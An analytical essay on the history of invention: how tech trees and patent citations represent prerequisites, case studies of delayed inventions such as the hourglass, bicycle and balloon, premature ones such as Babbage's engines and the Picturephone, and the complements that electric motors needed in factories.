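Histories of technology at least cover first inventions. When Fortier-Dubois described his historical tech tree in Asterisk, it had just over 1,550 technologies and 1,700 links. He compiled it by hand, mainly from Wikipedia, and usually includes an invention if it has its own page there and makes something new possible. He checked doubtful claims against scholarly work, but says many links are still missing.

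The tree has only about 1.1 links per technology. Connecting all 1,550 technologies would take at least 1,549 links, and the tree has only about 150 more than that. If every technology had just two direct prerequisites, there would be about 3,100 links, and some technologies, like the thermionic diode, need more than two. The tree is therefore far from a full list of prerequisites, and Fortier-Dubois does not claim it is one.

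Links that are not prerequisites make the order of invention look too rigid, while missing links make it look too flexible. For example, if the tree had no path from glassmaking to the neon lamp, it would appear that either could have come first. Nobody knows which error is larger, so counting the orders the tree permits would not measure how much freedom inventors had.

The dates are uncertain too. Someone could date the light-emitting diode to 1927, when Oleg Losev made a working version, to 1962, when American companies reinvented it, or to 1968, when Hewlett-Packard produced the first practical displays. Whether an invention from the intervening years comes before or after the diode depends on that choice. For ancient tools such as the bow, the tree uses the oldest known find, so a new excavation could reverse the order of two of them.

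The tree works better as a source of links to investigate. For example, it connects weather forecasting to the telegraph because earlier messages travelled too slowly to keep ahead of the weather. A historian can check that claim and ask whether some other fast signal would have worked. Fortier-Dubois does not think anyone can use the tree to predict the next big technology.

### Forecasting new combinations

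Fenoaltea, Santoro and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipating Innovation Using Large Language Models*, try to forecast inventions from the wording of patents, using 1.3 million European patents and about 7,200 codes for types of technology. They added the codes to the vocabulary of BERT, a fairly small language model, as if they were words, and trained the model to fill in missing words and codes in patents.

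The model represents every word and code as a list of numbers, with similar lists for those that appear in similar contexts. Fenoaltea and colleagues could therefore measure how similar the contexts of two codes were, even if no patent had contained both. They found that the contexts tend to become more similar before a patent first combines the two codes.

The strictest test used pairs of codes that had never appeared together before 2024, which the model ranked by similarity using patents from 2019 to 2023. A pair counted as a new combination only if it then appeared in 2024 patents much more often than chance would predict. The model ranked a pair that had combined above one that had not about 94% of the time. The other models tested, including one about 25 times as large, did so between 68% and 86% of the time.

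A score of 94% can still leave many false leads, because new combinations are so rare. The codes form nearly 26 million pairs, of which at most 0.005%, or about 1,300, counted as new combinations in the test. On average, 6% of the pairs that did not combine ranked above a given pair that did, which could mean about 1.5 million false leads. Someone looking for dangerous combinations could use the ranking to discard most pairs, but would still have far too many to examine.

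Pairs of technologies that first combined in 2023 were already more alike in 2006 than random pairs were, which Fenoaltea and colleagues describe as a signal almost 20 years in advance. But this similarity didn't show when the pairs would combine. Pairs from neighbouring fields are usually more alike than random pairs, and many of them may never combine.

The method also covers only pairs of existing codes. It does not test Kauffman's claim that people can't list what will become possible, because it forecasts new uses of known kinds of technology. A correct forecast identifies two likely ingredients of a coming invention, but does not show whether inventors could replace either of them.

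### Why a citation is not a prerequisite

Kim and Magee cite a survey of research managers which found that patent citations are a noisy but reasonably good indicator of what inventors learned from. But an inventor can learn from a patent without needing it. For example, a patent for a transistor switch might cite the relay it replaces, in which case the relay is an alternative rather than a prerequisite.

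Inventors also don't cite most of the technologies their inventions need. A smartphone can't work without electricity, but its patents don't have to cite the first battery. They cite work that bears on whether the invention is new, which is usually more recent and more similar.

Legal and commercial motives also distort patent citations. Fronzetti Colladon, Guardabascio and Venturini (2023), in *A new mapping of technological interdependence*, note that some applicants leave out relevant patents and that citations depend partly on the examiner. In computing and electronics, companies may cite earlier work to block competitors. Fronzetti Colladon and colleagues instead measured links by the similarity of the abstracts of 6.5 million patents, and found that fields influence one another more than citations suggest, so citations may miss real links. But similar wording doesn't show which technology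 depends on the other, and two patents may use the same words because they offer rival solutions to one problem.

The citation network can also produce strange dependencies. In Pichler and colleagues' model, the growth of multipurpose hand tools and emergency protective circuits depends heavily on research in a field that covers medical diagnosis and surgery, although hand tools can be made without any knowledge of surgery.

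*Dynamics of technology emergence in innovation networks* uses more than three million biomedical citations to reconstruct paths from early research to a product on the market. Tracing citations back from a successful product in this way can identify the bottlenecks that researchers met, but not other routes they could have taken.

*The Scientific Contribution Graph* (2026) comes closer to measuring prerequisites, because it extracts them from what scientific papers report. It also provides a test in which a language model receives a target technology and 100 candidates, and must rank the real prerequisites first. A model that did this well could help planners find steps they had overlooked. But the test's correct answers come from what researchers built on, and other technologies might also have worked.

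## Inventions that came long after they were possible

Citation networks and tech trees give little idea of how long an invention was possible before anyone made it. To find out, historians have to study inventions one at a time, dating the last technical prerequisite and the invention itself, then trying to explain the gap. Sometimes they find that they overlooked a prerequisite. Crawford (2022) was once surprised that navies didn't send messages by flag until the late 1700s, but then learned that crews needed telescopes to read distant flags, and the telescope dates only from the early 1600s.

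*Epistemic standards for "Why did it take so long to invent X?"*, an essay on the blog The Roots of Progress, says that anyone who thinks an invention could have come much earlier should check every part, material and manufacturing process. It counts an invention as possible only when people could make a practical version. Working light bulbs existed decades before Thomas Edison's, but they cost too much or burned out too quickly to light a house. Historians can instead use the first crude demonstration, as long as they use it for both the earliest possible date and the actual date. If they compare the earliest possible date of a demonstration with the actual date of a finished product, the years spent improving the invention look like neglect.

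### The hourglass

People have blown glass for about 2,000 years, but the earliest evidence of an hourglass is a fresco that Ambrogio Lorenzetti painted in Siena in 1338. The hourglass therefore appeared about 1,300 years after it became possible. It may have been invented some decades before the fresco, which shows only that hourglasses already existed.

An hourglass keeps time only if its neck is the right width for the grains. Unenumerated's *A very underrated invention* (2013) argues that glass-blowers needed a lot of trial and error to get this right. The University of Houston's *The Hourglass* points out that the grains also have to flow freely and stay dry in humid air. A French household recipe of 1394 for hourglass sand involves boiling marble dust in wine, skimming it and drying it in the sun, nine times.

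A Roman workshop could have made an hourglass. Makers didn't have to blow a precise neck in one piece, because until about 1760 they joined two separate bulbs with cord and wax. Trial and error takes effort, but it isn't a technological prerequisite, so prerequisites explain very little of the delay.

Weak demand explains more of the delay. Greek and Roman courts already timed speeches with water clocks. The hourglass was better mainly in cold places, because it doesn't freeze, and at sea, because a ship's motion doesn't disturb it. It appeared within a few decades of the mechanical clock, although the two use unrelated techniques. Unenumerated suggests that they arrived together because they complemented each other. The clock rang the hours for a whole town, while the hourglass measured shorter periods wherever people carried it. This is plausible, and a shared technical prerequisite could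 hardly explain the coincidence. But the Romans also had ships and cold provinces, so there must have been some demand.

### The bicycle

Crawford (2019) found that the bicycle arrived in several steps. Each step has its own prerequisites and slack. The last column of the table is a rough judgement based on the evidence below.

| Step | Date | Possible missing prerequisites | Slack that survives |
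|---|---|---|---|
| Two wheels, no pedals | 1817 | Bearings | Centuries, unless it needed ball bearings |
| Pedals on the front wheel | 1860s | None obvious | Most of the time since 1817 |
| Pedals driving the wheel by a chain | 1885 | Cheap steel tube, precise chains, wire-spoked wheels | About 15 years at most |

In 1817 the German baron Karl von Drais built a two-wheeler from wood, with iron tyres, that riders pushed along with their feet. Both materials are ancient, but Nick Szabo, who writes Unenumerated, pointed out that Drais reportedly also used brass bearings to reduce friction. The essay on standards of evidence calls these ball bearings, which were much newer, while The Roots of Progress says only "brass bearings" in its list of late inventions. If they were plain brass sleeves, a medieval clockmaker could have made them.

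Bad roads, a popular explanation for the delay, probably made the bicycle less useful but didn't stop anyone from building one. IEEE Spectrum's *It Took the Bicycle 200 Years to Find Its Way* notes that Drais's heavy machine had too few hard roads to run on. But Crawford argues that people could ride on dirt roads and pavements, and that roads improved only after bicycles became common, partly because cyclists demanded it. Drais covered nearly 16 kilometres in little more than an hour, faster than a typical horse-drawn carriage.

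Inventors had wanted a human-powered vehicle for centuries. The Venetian engineer Giovanni Fontana described one in the early 1400s, and a London journal recorded an attempt in 1774 that reached six miles an hour. But these inventors all designed four-wheeled carriages, which were too heavy, and Drais began with one too before switching to two wheels. For someone improving a carriage part by part, a two-wheeled design was several changes away, like a distant peak on one of Kauffman's landscapes, so it was less obvious than it looks in hindsight.

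Pedals are the most puzzling step because the earliest ones didn't need steel tube, chains or rubber. They turned the front wheel directly, on machines that still had wooden frames. Some people claim that an inventor added pedals as early as 1839, but they became common only in the 1860s. Much of the wait was probably because people lost interest in Drais's machine after injuries and angry pedestrians ended the craze for it of 1818 and 1819.

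The chain-driven "safety bicycle" of 1885 was delayed far less. Makers didn't have metal frames, wire-spoked wheels and solid rubber tyres until about 1870, and Crawford thinks a good chain at an acceptable price probably required advanced metalworking. In 2019 he looked to culture and economic growth for the deepest explanation of the bicycle's late arrival, but by 2022 he was largely satisfied with manufacturing and the size of the market. Those explanations fit the safety bicycle, but manufacturing doesn't explain why nobody added pedals sooner.

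### The hot-air balloon

The Montgolfier brothers first showed a hot-air balloon to the French public in 1783. The most likely hidden prerequisite is cloth light enough to lift and woven tightly enough to hold hot air.

A cubic metre of air weighs about 1.23 kilograms at 15°C and 0.95 at 100°C, so each cubic metre of hot air in a balloon lifts about 0.28 kilograms. A round balloon 15 metres across holds about 1,770 cubic metres and lifts about 490 kilograms. Its surface is about 710 square metres, so cloth of 0.3 kilograms per square metre would weigh about 210 kilograms, leaving 280 for a fire, a basket and passengers. A balloon made of heavier cloth would only have to be bigger, because lift grows with the cube of the diameter and the weight of the cloth with the square.

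The cloth for a hot-air balloon didn't have to be perfectly woven. The Montgolfiers, who came from a family of papermakers, lined their balloon with paper to keep the hot air in. Europeans had made paper since the Middle Ages, and people in China had long released small paper lanterns that rise on hot air.

The balloon's 710 square metres of handmade cloth was expensive, but a king could have afforded it by the early seventeenth century, when a large warship carried more than 1,000 square metres of sail. So even if an invention counts as possible only once someone can afford it, the balloon came about 150 years late.

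The hot-air balloon probably came late because no one had both the idea and a reason to pay for it, since a balloon that drifts with the wind has few practical uses. Once people had seen one fly, Asterisk notes, aeronauts were filling balloons with lighter gases within months. Those gas balloons could not have come much earlier, because Henry Cavendish first described hydrogen as a distinct gas only in 1766.

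### The wheeled suitcase

Quartz's *20 inventions that should have existed centuries earlier* dates wheeled luggage to 1970. That is less than a century after it became possible. The wheel is thousands of years older, but wheeled luggage also required suitcases, which came into common use only in the late nineteenth century, and smooth floors, which large railway stations had by then.

Quartz attributes the late arrival of wheeled luggage to porters. Luggage owners had little reason to add wheels because porters carried their bags, and porters had little reason because they didn't own the bags and already had carts. The explanation is plausible, but The Roots of Progress lists wheeled luggage among the cases that still need a more convincing analysis. Crawford doubts that it needs one, because he expects minor conveniences to take a long time to appear.

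### Explanations for a long wait

Naval flags and the safety bicycle came late mostly because necessary technical steps were missing, but a lack of demand better explains the delay of the hourglass and the suitcase.

Lack of demand can't explain why the flying shuttle, a device that speeds up weaving, came so late. The economic historian Anton Howes, whom Crawford quotes, points out that John Kay made it in 1733 by adding some wood and string to a loom. Weavers had worked without it for about 5,000 years, and wool had been England's main industry since the Middle Ages. It came late because too few people were looking for improvements. In other cases, many people are working on a problem but nobody has enough of the knowledge needed to solve it. Construction Physics' *How Long Do We Wait for New Inventions?* gives the example of the maser, the forerunner of the laser. Physicists had known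 for over 30 years how radiation can stimulate atoms to emit more of it, and engineers knew how to build oscillators with feedback. Charles Townes combined the two in 1951, when few people in either field knew much about the other.

Social resistance to inventions is easy to document. Kay's shuttle was illegal because it saved labour, and angry weavers drove him to France. Mary Anderson patented a windscreen wiper in 1903 but found no manufacturer willing to license it. Quartz recounts that in 1937 Sylvan Goldman had to hire actors to push the first shopping carts because customers refused to use them. But in all three cases the resistance came after the invention. Such resistance explains slow adoption, but it can explain late invention only if people expected hostility and gave up beforehand.

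Chance also affects when an invention appears. Crawford compares invention to a random process whose speed depends on how many people are trying and how much others want the result. Suppose n people could each make an invention, and each has a small chance p of doing so in any year. The expected wait is then about 1/(np) years. If p is one in 10,000, the average wait is about a century with 100 people and about a year with 10,000.

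Some delays will be much longer than average by luck alone. If 1,000 inventions each have an expected delay of 20 years, about 80 will take more than 50 years and about seven will take more than a century. Someone who collects striking delays will find those seven, so famous cases are a poor guide to the typical delay. But luck can't explain 1,300 years without an hourglass unless hardly anyone was looking for such a device.

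### A count of 166 inventions

Estimating the typical delay requires a list of inventions that weren't selected for being delayed. In Construction Physics, Brian Potter took 190 major inventions and used Claude Opus 4.7, a language model made by Anthropic, to estimate how much earlier each could have appeared. The test was whether skilled engineers and craftsmen in a well-equipped workshop of the period could have built a working example within five years, regardless of whether anyone would have bought it. This hypothetical team could learn by experiment and build one simple precursor, such as the mercury pump that gave Edison a good vacuum, but it could not make new scientific discoveries.

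For 166 of the 190 inventions, the model gave the earliest date at which a lucky team could have succeeded and a later date by which several teams would probably have succeeded independently. The thermionic diode of 1904, for example, depended on Edison's observation in 1883 that current flows in only one direction through a modified lamp. The model put the earliest date for the diode between 1883 and 1890 and the later one in the late 1890s. Most of the 24 inventions without dates were scientific discoveries, such as X-rays, or lucky accidents, such as the first synthetic purple dye.

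Potter answers the question in his title with "Mostly not very long". Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) uses the aeroplane as a typical case. Powered flight needed a light but powerful engine, which existed by about 1880, so the earliest feasible date is the late 1880s. The Wright brothers flew about 15 years later, in 1903. The delay was far longer for a few inventions. The stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete came very late, and canning and the Jacquard loom, which wove patterns automatically, came fairly late.

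Potter had the model check its claims about 20 of the inventions against reliable sources, then checked those sources himself. About 97% of the claims were accurate. But a model can get every date right and still be wrong about what held an invention back, and Potter could judge that only for the few inventions he knew well. A model that has learned from conventional histories may also treat the route inventors took as the only one, and so underestimate the slack.

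The ban on new discoveries has a similar effect. Edison's observation required only a lamp with an extra electrode, so someone might have made it earlier, but the method doesn't count any delay before 1883. The list also leaves out inventions that are possible today but that nobody has made yet, which may include some of the longest delays.

Even so, this is better evidence than a handful of anecdotes, and it supports the determinist premise that inventions usually follow soon after they become possible. Determinists can't conclude from this that the order of inventions is fixed, because a wait of 15 years, like the aeroplane's, is long enough for another technology to come first.

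### Whether the waits are getting shorter

Crawford thinks the normal delay between an invention becoming possible and someone inventing it is many years for recent inventions, was several decades in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and was centuries before that. He argues that research laboratories and investors now put several teams to work as soon as an invention looks feasible. This is plausible for inventions that many people can foresee.

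Inventors in the United States now claim the same invention less often than they used to, which is the opposite of what we would expect if more people were looking for each one. When two applicants claimed the same invention, the patent office could hold a proceeding called an interference to decide who had made it first. *Spreading Out Across Expanding Idea Space* (Ganguli, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate of interferences has fallen by 98%. It also compares the text of more than 11 million patents from 1836 to 2023 and finds that inventions have become less and less alike. There are many more researchers than there used to be, but they have spread out over many more ideas, so the number looking for any particular invention may have fallen. Weitzman's model would suggest this when possible combinations multiply faster than the means to test them.

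Recent delays also look short because histories leave out inventions that are possible but not yet made. If an invention became possible in 2000 and someone has already made it, the delay can't have been more than 26 years. Delays have probably shrunk for inventions with large and obvious markets, but nobody has shown that they have shrunk in general.

### What people can do with slack

When an invention is possible but hasn't been made, effort alone can bring it forward, and the chance model gives an idea of how much. Suppose so few people are looking that the expected wait is 100 years, a success rate of 0.01 a year. A funded team that adds 0.1 a year cuts the expected wait to 1/0.11, or about nine years. If ten such teams are already at work, the expected wait is one year, and an eleventh team shortens it by about a month.

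The long delays in history don't show that people can hold back an invention that is in demand. They arose mostly because few people wanted the invention or thought of it, and neither is true of a dangerous technology that many people are trying to build. Kay's competitors copied his shuttle at once, although copying it was illegal. Stopping one of the ten teams would lengthen the expected wait only from 12 months to just over 13.

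Using slack also requires knowing what to look for. Ridley remarks in *Why does nobody see new technology coming?* that innovations look inevitable afterwards, although hardly anyone foresees them. In 1990, a colleague of his wrote a long report on the future of telecommunications that left out mobile phones. Funders can sometimes avoid this problem by naming a goal instead of a design, but that may not be enough. In 1696, the French mathematician Jacques Ozanam set his readers the problem of designing a carriage that needs no horse, and Drais's two-wheeler did not appear until 121 years later.

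## Inventions that came before the technologies they needed

Some inventors have designed, built and even sold devices that depended on things that didn't exist yet. Such a device may not work at all, may work only at a prohibitive cost, or may work but lack something else it needs to be useful, such as other people to use it with.

### Steam-powered aircraft

In 1842 the English inventor William Henson patented the Aerial Steam Carriage, a passenger aircraft with a wingspan of 46 metres and a planned weight of about 1.4 tonnes. It had a sensible layout, with fixed wings, a tail and propellers, but no steam engine of the time was light enough for it.

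In level flight, lift equals weight. Drag is the weight divided by the lift-to-drag ratio, r, and the power needed to overcome it is drag times speed. For each kilogram of aircraft, the engine must therefore supply

P/m = gv/(ηr),

where g is 9.8 m/s², v is the speed and η is the fraction of the engine's power that the propellers turn into thrust. Plausible values for an early aeroplane are 13 metres a second for v, 6 for r and 0.75 for η. These give about 28 watts per kilogram, or 38 horsepower per tonne. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 weighed about 340 kilograms with its pilot and had a 12-horsepower engine, which is 35 horsepower per tonne.

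Those figures are for the whole aircraft. If the engine, boiler, fuel and water make up a third of the weight, they must supply about 105 horsepower per tonne of their own weight. The locomotive *Rocket* of 1829 supplied about five. Leaving out a locomotive's wheels and heavy frame might have doubled that figure, and Henson's very large wings would have let him fly more slowly on perhaps a third less power. Even then, an engine like *Rocket*'s would have supplied only about a seventh of the power he needed. Engines had improved since 1829, but none available to him came close, and the steam-powered models he tested with John Stringfellow could not sustain flight.

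By the 1890s, power was no longer the main obstacle. Clément Ader's *Éole*, which weighed 300 kilograms and had about 20 horsepower, hopped some 50 metres in 1890. Hiram Maxim's 3.6-tonne machine had 360 horsepower, and in 1894 it lifted off its track and broke the guard rail meant to hold it down. The *Éole* had about twice as much power per tonne as the Wrights' later aircraft, and Maxim's machine had about three times as much, but neither inventor had an adequate way to control an aircraft in flight.

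Steam would also have kept flights short. An engine that lets its steam escape uses about 10 kilograms of water per horsepower per hour, so an hour at 20 horsepower would take about 200 kilograms, two-thirds of the *Éole*'s weight. A condenser recovers the water but adds weight and drag. Later engineers solved these problems well enough for the brothers George and William Besler to fly a steam-powered biplane in California in 1933.

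### Babbage's engines

Charles Babbage designed his difference engines to produce mathematical tables without human error, using only addition. For example, the squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 differ by 3, 5 and 7, and these differences rise by 2 each time. Adding 2 to 7 gives the next difference, 9, and adding 9 to 16 gives the next square, 25. Wheels that add and carry can therefore tabulate squares, and extra columns of wheels can handle more complicated functions.

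*The building of a time machine* (Swade, 2000) reports that the British government spent about £17,500 on Babbage's Difference Engine No. 1, and that after eleven years he had only half of its 25,000 parts. A steam locomotive cost £784 in 1831, so the unfinished engine cost about as much as 22 locomotives.

Almost every account Swade read blamed Babbage's failure on the limits of nineteenth-century engineering. To test this, he led a project at the Science Museum in London to build Difference Engine No. 2, a later design with only 8,000 parts that Babbage never tried to build. According to the Computer History Museum's *A Modern Sequel*, the builders matched Babbage's materials and never exceeded the precision he could have achieved. They finished the calculating section in 1991 and the printer in 2002, and the machine works.

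The project is strong evidence that precision did not stop Babbage. It is weaker evidence about cost, because the museum used modern manufacturing methods, which make it much easier to produce thousands of accurate parts. Even so, a small test piece took four years instead of the expected one year, and Tech Monitor put the project's cost by 1991 at £750,000.

Money and management explain much of Babbage's failure. His project had no budget or completion date, and he fell out with his engineer over compensation. The Swedish printer Georg Scheutz and his son Edvard, who had read about Babbage's work, completed a smaller difference engine in 1853. The British government later bought a copy for about £1,200, 7% of what it had spent on Babbage's. The Scheutz engine worked with 15 digits, while Difference Engine No. 2 works with 31. So a difference engine was affordable in Babbage's lifetime, but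 only if it was more modest than his.

### The Picturephone

AT&T, which then ran most of the American telephone system, opened public video-telephone booths in three cities in 1964. A three-minute call cost $16 to $27. In 1970 it began offering the Picturephone to offices in Pittsburgh for $160 a month, including 30 minutes of calls. Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion* reports that company officials predicted 100,000 subscribers by 1975 and three million by the mid-1980s. The number of subscribers peaked at 453 in early 1973, after AT&T had spent more than $500 million.

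The Picturephone worked, but its picture was small and black-and-white and used about 300 times as much transmission capacity as the sound. *Video Chat Is Helping Us Stay Connected in Lockdown* (Uenuma, 2020) quotes AT&T's historian, Sheldon Hochheiser, on two further problems: customers could use a Picturephone only with people who also had one, and most people turned out not to want to be seen on the telephone.

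An invented example shows how these problems interact. Suppose a customer makes 200 calls a month and would pay $2 extra for a picture on each. If everyone had a set, the picture would be worth $400 a month. At $160 a month, a subscription is worth buying only if at least 40% of the calls go to people with sets. Below that share, customers have a reason to leave, which makes the service less useful for those who stay. AT&T later cut the price to $75, which would lower the threshold to about 19%. But if the picture is worth only 20 cents a call, neither price would attract anyone, because the service would be worth just $40 a month even if everybody else had a set.

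The evidence suggests that AT&T had both problems. Elton (1991) notes in *Forecasting the Demand for New Broadband Services* that laboratory research found the picture much less valuable than promoters of video conferencing had assumed. But he also describes an encouraging trial in the criminal justice system of Phoenix, Arizona. This fits the network explanation, since a trial within one system can equip many of the people who need to see each other.

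Video calls are now routine, although Invention & Technology concluded that there was "no real need" for the Picturephone. People make them on phones and computers they bought for other reasons, over connections they already pay for. The Picturephone had no such devices or connections to build on. When adding a picture costs almost nothing, people may use it even if it is worth only a few cents to them.

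### Losev's light-emitting diode

In the 1920s Oleg Losev, a technician in a Soviet radio laboratory, noticed that silicon carbide crystals in radio receivers glowed when a current passed through them. The British engineer Henry Round had reported a similar glow in 1907, but Losev apparently did not know about it. Zheludev, in *The life and times of the LED*, credits Losev with inventing the light-emitting diode because he studied the effect in detail and saw a use for it. Losev measured the current at which the light appeared, showed that heat did not cause it, and switched it on and off up to 78,500 times a second. In 1927 he applied for a patent on using the light to send telegraph and telephone signals.

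Losev also related the light's frequency, ν, to the voltage across the diode, V, by the formula ν = eV/h, where e is the electron's charge and h is Planck's constant. For example, two volts correspond to red light.

Losev's diode worked, but silicon carbide gives off very little light. An electron in this crystal can rarely release its energy as light unless it also exchanges momentum with the vibrating atoms, so most of the energy becomes heat. Gallium arsenide doesn't have this problem. RadioLocman's *The long history of light-emitting diodes* dates the first report of infrared light from simple gallium arsenide diodes to 1955, and four American groups made lasers from the material in 1962. Losev's diode is therefore a borderline case, because it worked but needed a better material to be useful.

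### What early attempts contribute

Early attempts speed up later work only if they leave something useful and later inventors know about it. In 1899 the Wrights asked the Smithsonian Institution for publications on flight, and they learned a great deal from Otto Lilienthal's glider experiments. Earlier steam engines were of little use to them because their engine ran on petrol.

Babbage helped the Scheutzes, but his most ambitious design, the Analytical Engine, had much less influence. It had most of the logical features of a modern computer, but he never built it. The Computer History Museum says his designs were a "historical curiosity" for over 150 years. Howard Aiken, who conceived the Harvard Mark I computer of 1944, admired Babbage. But the Mark I originally could not choose between instructions based on an earlier result, as the Analytical Engine was meant to do, so engineers had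 to develop this ability again.

Losev died of hunger in 1942 during the siege of Leningrad, leaving no students or co-authors. A 1951 American paper on silicon carbide cited him, so he was not completely forgotten. His measurements would probably not have saved the 1962 groups much time, because progress required a different crystal.

*Illusion of Failure* argues that the Picturephone helped pave the way for modern video calls. It may have kept the idea alive, but the technology behind today's calls developed by a different route. Uenuma traces it to a camera that let Cambridge researchers watch a coffee pot. The camera was connected to the web in 1993, and webcams, Skype and smartphones followed. In 1992, AT&T repeated part of its mistake with a $1,500 videophone that sold only about 30,000 units.

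In these cases, general knowledge, such as how wings behave, stayed useful longer than detailed work on a particular device. The sample is small and may be biased, because people may remember an early attempt that helped later work as the first stage of a success rather than as a failure.

### Paying for the missing step

Money spent on a protective technology before its prerequisites exist is largely wasted unless it goes to the missing step. Early aviation shows how much money can be lost this way. The American scientist Samuel Langley flew an unmanned steam-powered model for about a kilometre in 1896, and the War Department then gave him $50,000 to build an aircraft that could carry a person. His team developed a 52-horsepower petrol engine, more than four times as powerful as the Wrights', for an aircraft of similar weight. The aircraft fell into the Potomac River on both attempts in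 1903, the second time nine days before the Wrights flew. The Wrights had spent about $1,000, and had worked out control with gliders before they built an engine.

Messenger-RNA vaccines, which give cells instructions for making part of a pathogen, are a protective technology that had to wait for other inventions. In 1990 researchers showed that mouse muscle could make proteins from injected RNA. But RNA caused inflammation and broke down easily, so building vaccine factories then would have achieved little. The vaccines still needed, among other things, a chemical change that reduced the inflammation, which Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman reported in 2005, and fatty particles that carried the RNA into cells. Karikó had struggled for years to get grants for this work, so a funder who recognised its importance could have made a large difference with little money.

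Early spending on the product itself can still help if cost is the only obstacle and making more units lowers that cost, as it did with solar panels. If a communication device is of little use because too few people have one, a funder can equip a whole group whose members need to communicate with each other, instead of spreading the same number of devices across a country.

### How to tell in advance

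Calculation is the best guide to whether a device can work at all. Henson could have compared the weight of existing engines with the power that flight required, although nobody in 1842 knew the drag of a wing very accurately. A small working model can test the principle before anyone pays for the full machine. The part of Difference Engine No. 1 that Babbage completed in 1832 worked, but the slow production of the remaining parts suggested that the whole machine would be expensive.

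Demand is harder to test. Elton found no evidence that surveys of potential users help predict it. Utley's *The Perils Of Market Research* describes an AT&T survey in which 29% of business customers were interested in the Picturephone even at $60 to $80 a month. Trials are more informative, but Elton argues that they need enough connected users and enough time for the novelty to wear off. The trial in Phoenix was successful but did not lead to wider use. A free trial can at least separate price from other obstacles, since price can't be the reason people leave a free device unused.

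Informed people have badly underestimated some technologies and overestimated others. Lord Kelvin said in 1896 that he had no faith in any flight except ballooning, and Wilbur Wright later admitted telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. In 1968 the president of Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, dismissed doubts about the Picturephone by comparing them to early doubts about the telephone. In the late 1970s, technical experts expected electronic mail to beat the fax machine in business because it needed far less data to send text, but fax caught on first.

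These stories can't show how often experts are wrong, because people are more likely to retell mistakes than correct forecasts. Elton's review is somewhat better evidence. It found that, apart from audio conferencing, very few field trials of new telecommunications services in the previous 25 years had shown significant demand. Wymbs and Schnaars (2004), in *On the persistence of lackluster demand*, call the videophone an extreme case, but they also say that smooth, rapid growth isn't the most likely outcome for radically new products in general.

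People can misjudge which step was missing even in hindsight, as most accounts of Babbage did, so a funder should test several explanations before committing most of the money. Suppose a funder has $100 million and a 50% chance of choosing the right step. If $10 million of tests raises that chance to 80%, the expected amount spent on the right step rises from $50 million to $72 million.

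## General purpose technologies and the complements they wait for

The Picturephone needed other users before it could be worth much to anyone. Many successful technologies also needed a further invention, skill or reorganisation, which economists call a complement, before they had their main effect. This sometimes took decades. A general purpose technology needs complements in many places at once, because many sectors use it, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions in those sectors.

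A technology's complements are prerequisites of its main effect, not of the technology itself. An electric motor runs well in an old factory, but if it raises output only in a factory with a new layout, the layout is a prerequisite of the higher output. A technology therefore has two dates, one when people invent it and another when it has its main effect.

### Why both sides invest too little

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg published the standard model of general purpose technologies in 1995. In it, several sectors use a core technology, such as the motor. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) quotes their explanation that a better core makes research in those sectors more productive. Better applications also increase demand for the core, and so the return to improving it. If z is the quality of the core and T is the quality of one sector's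 own inventions, a small rise in either is worth more when the other is high.

Suppose a better motor would cost its maker $22 million to develop, and each of four industries would have to spend $2 million redesigning its machines to use it. Each industry would gain $10 million, but only if it had both the new motor and the redesigned machines. Together, these changes would cost $30 million and bring in $40 million. But if the maker could charge only half of what the industries gain, it would receive $20 million, which doesn't cover the cost of development. It therefore wouldn't develop the motor, and the industries would have no reason to redesign their machines.

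If the maker can charge 60%, it receives $24 million, each industry keeps $4 million, and everyone makes a profit. Even then, all four industries have to take part, because three would bring the maker only $18 million. Each industry that redesigns its machines therefore helps the other three without being paid for it. The maker may also hold back because it expects the industries to wait, while they wait for the maker.

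No way of dividing the gains solves the problem in general, because each side pays the full cost of improving its own part but gets only a share of the benefit, and the two shares can't both be 100%. A large customer can help by promising in advance to buy, since the maker then no longer has to guess whether anyone will use the improvement.

David and Wright suspect that economists now apply the term "general purpose technology" too freely. Published lists run from the waterwheel to the internet, and history may be too short for so many separate revolutions. The electric motor qualifies more clearly than most.

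### From one shaft to a motor for each machine

The economic historian Paul David (1990) remarked in *The Dynamo and the Computer* that an observer in 1900 could have seen electric generators everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American factories probably first used electric motors in 1883. The table's figures come from Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, and the shares are of the total capacity for driving machinery.

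| Year | Electric motors | Steam engines | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | 78% | 127 |
| 1899 | 5% | 81% | 146 |
| 1909 | 25% | 65% | 167 |
| 1919 | 53% | 39% | 187 |
| 1929 | 78% | 16% | 322 |

Between 1899 and 1919, electric motors grew from a twentieth of capacity to more than half, but output per hour rose by only 28%. It rose by 72% over the next ten years.

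Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, attributes the delay to how factories used their motors. In a steam-powered factory, a single engine turned long metal shafts under the ceiling of every floor, and belts carried the power down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use.

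At first, owners replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts. One motor in a Connecticut textile mill drove 1,200 looms this way. In the 1890s some factories changed to "group drive", in which several smaller motors each turned a short shaft for one group of machines. A workshop could now face in any direction. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with shops in six separate wings, which a central engine could hardly have driven by belt. In the last stage, "unit drive", every machine had its own motor. A few manufacturers tried this before 1900, but it became the usual method only in the 1920s.

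Energy savings were too small to explain why factories switched to electric drive. Group drive typically saved 20% to 25% of the coal, but energy was only about 0.5% to 3% of production costs, so the saving was less than 1% of those costs. Unit drive needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to meet the peak demand of its own machine.

The larger gains came from rearranging the factory. Without shafts, owners could place machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead and build lighter roofs, since the roofs no longer carried the shafting. The US Government Printing Office added 40 presses without adding floor area. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20% to 30% or more with the same space, machines and workers. These were the manufacturers' own estimates, and those satisfied with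 the change were probably the most likely to report, but even a much smaller gain would have outweighed the saving in coal.

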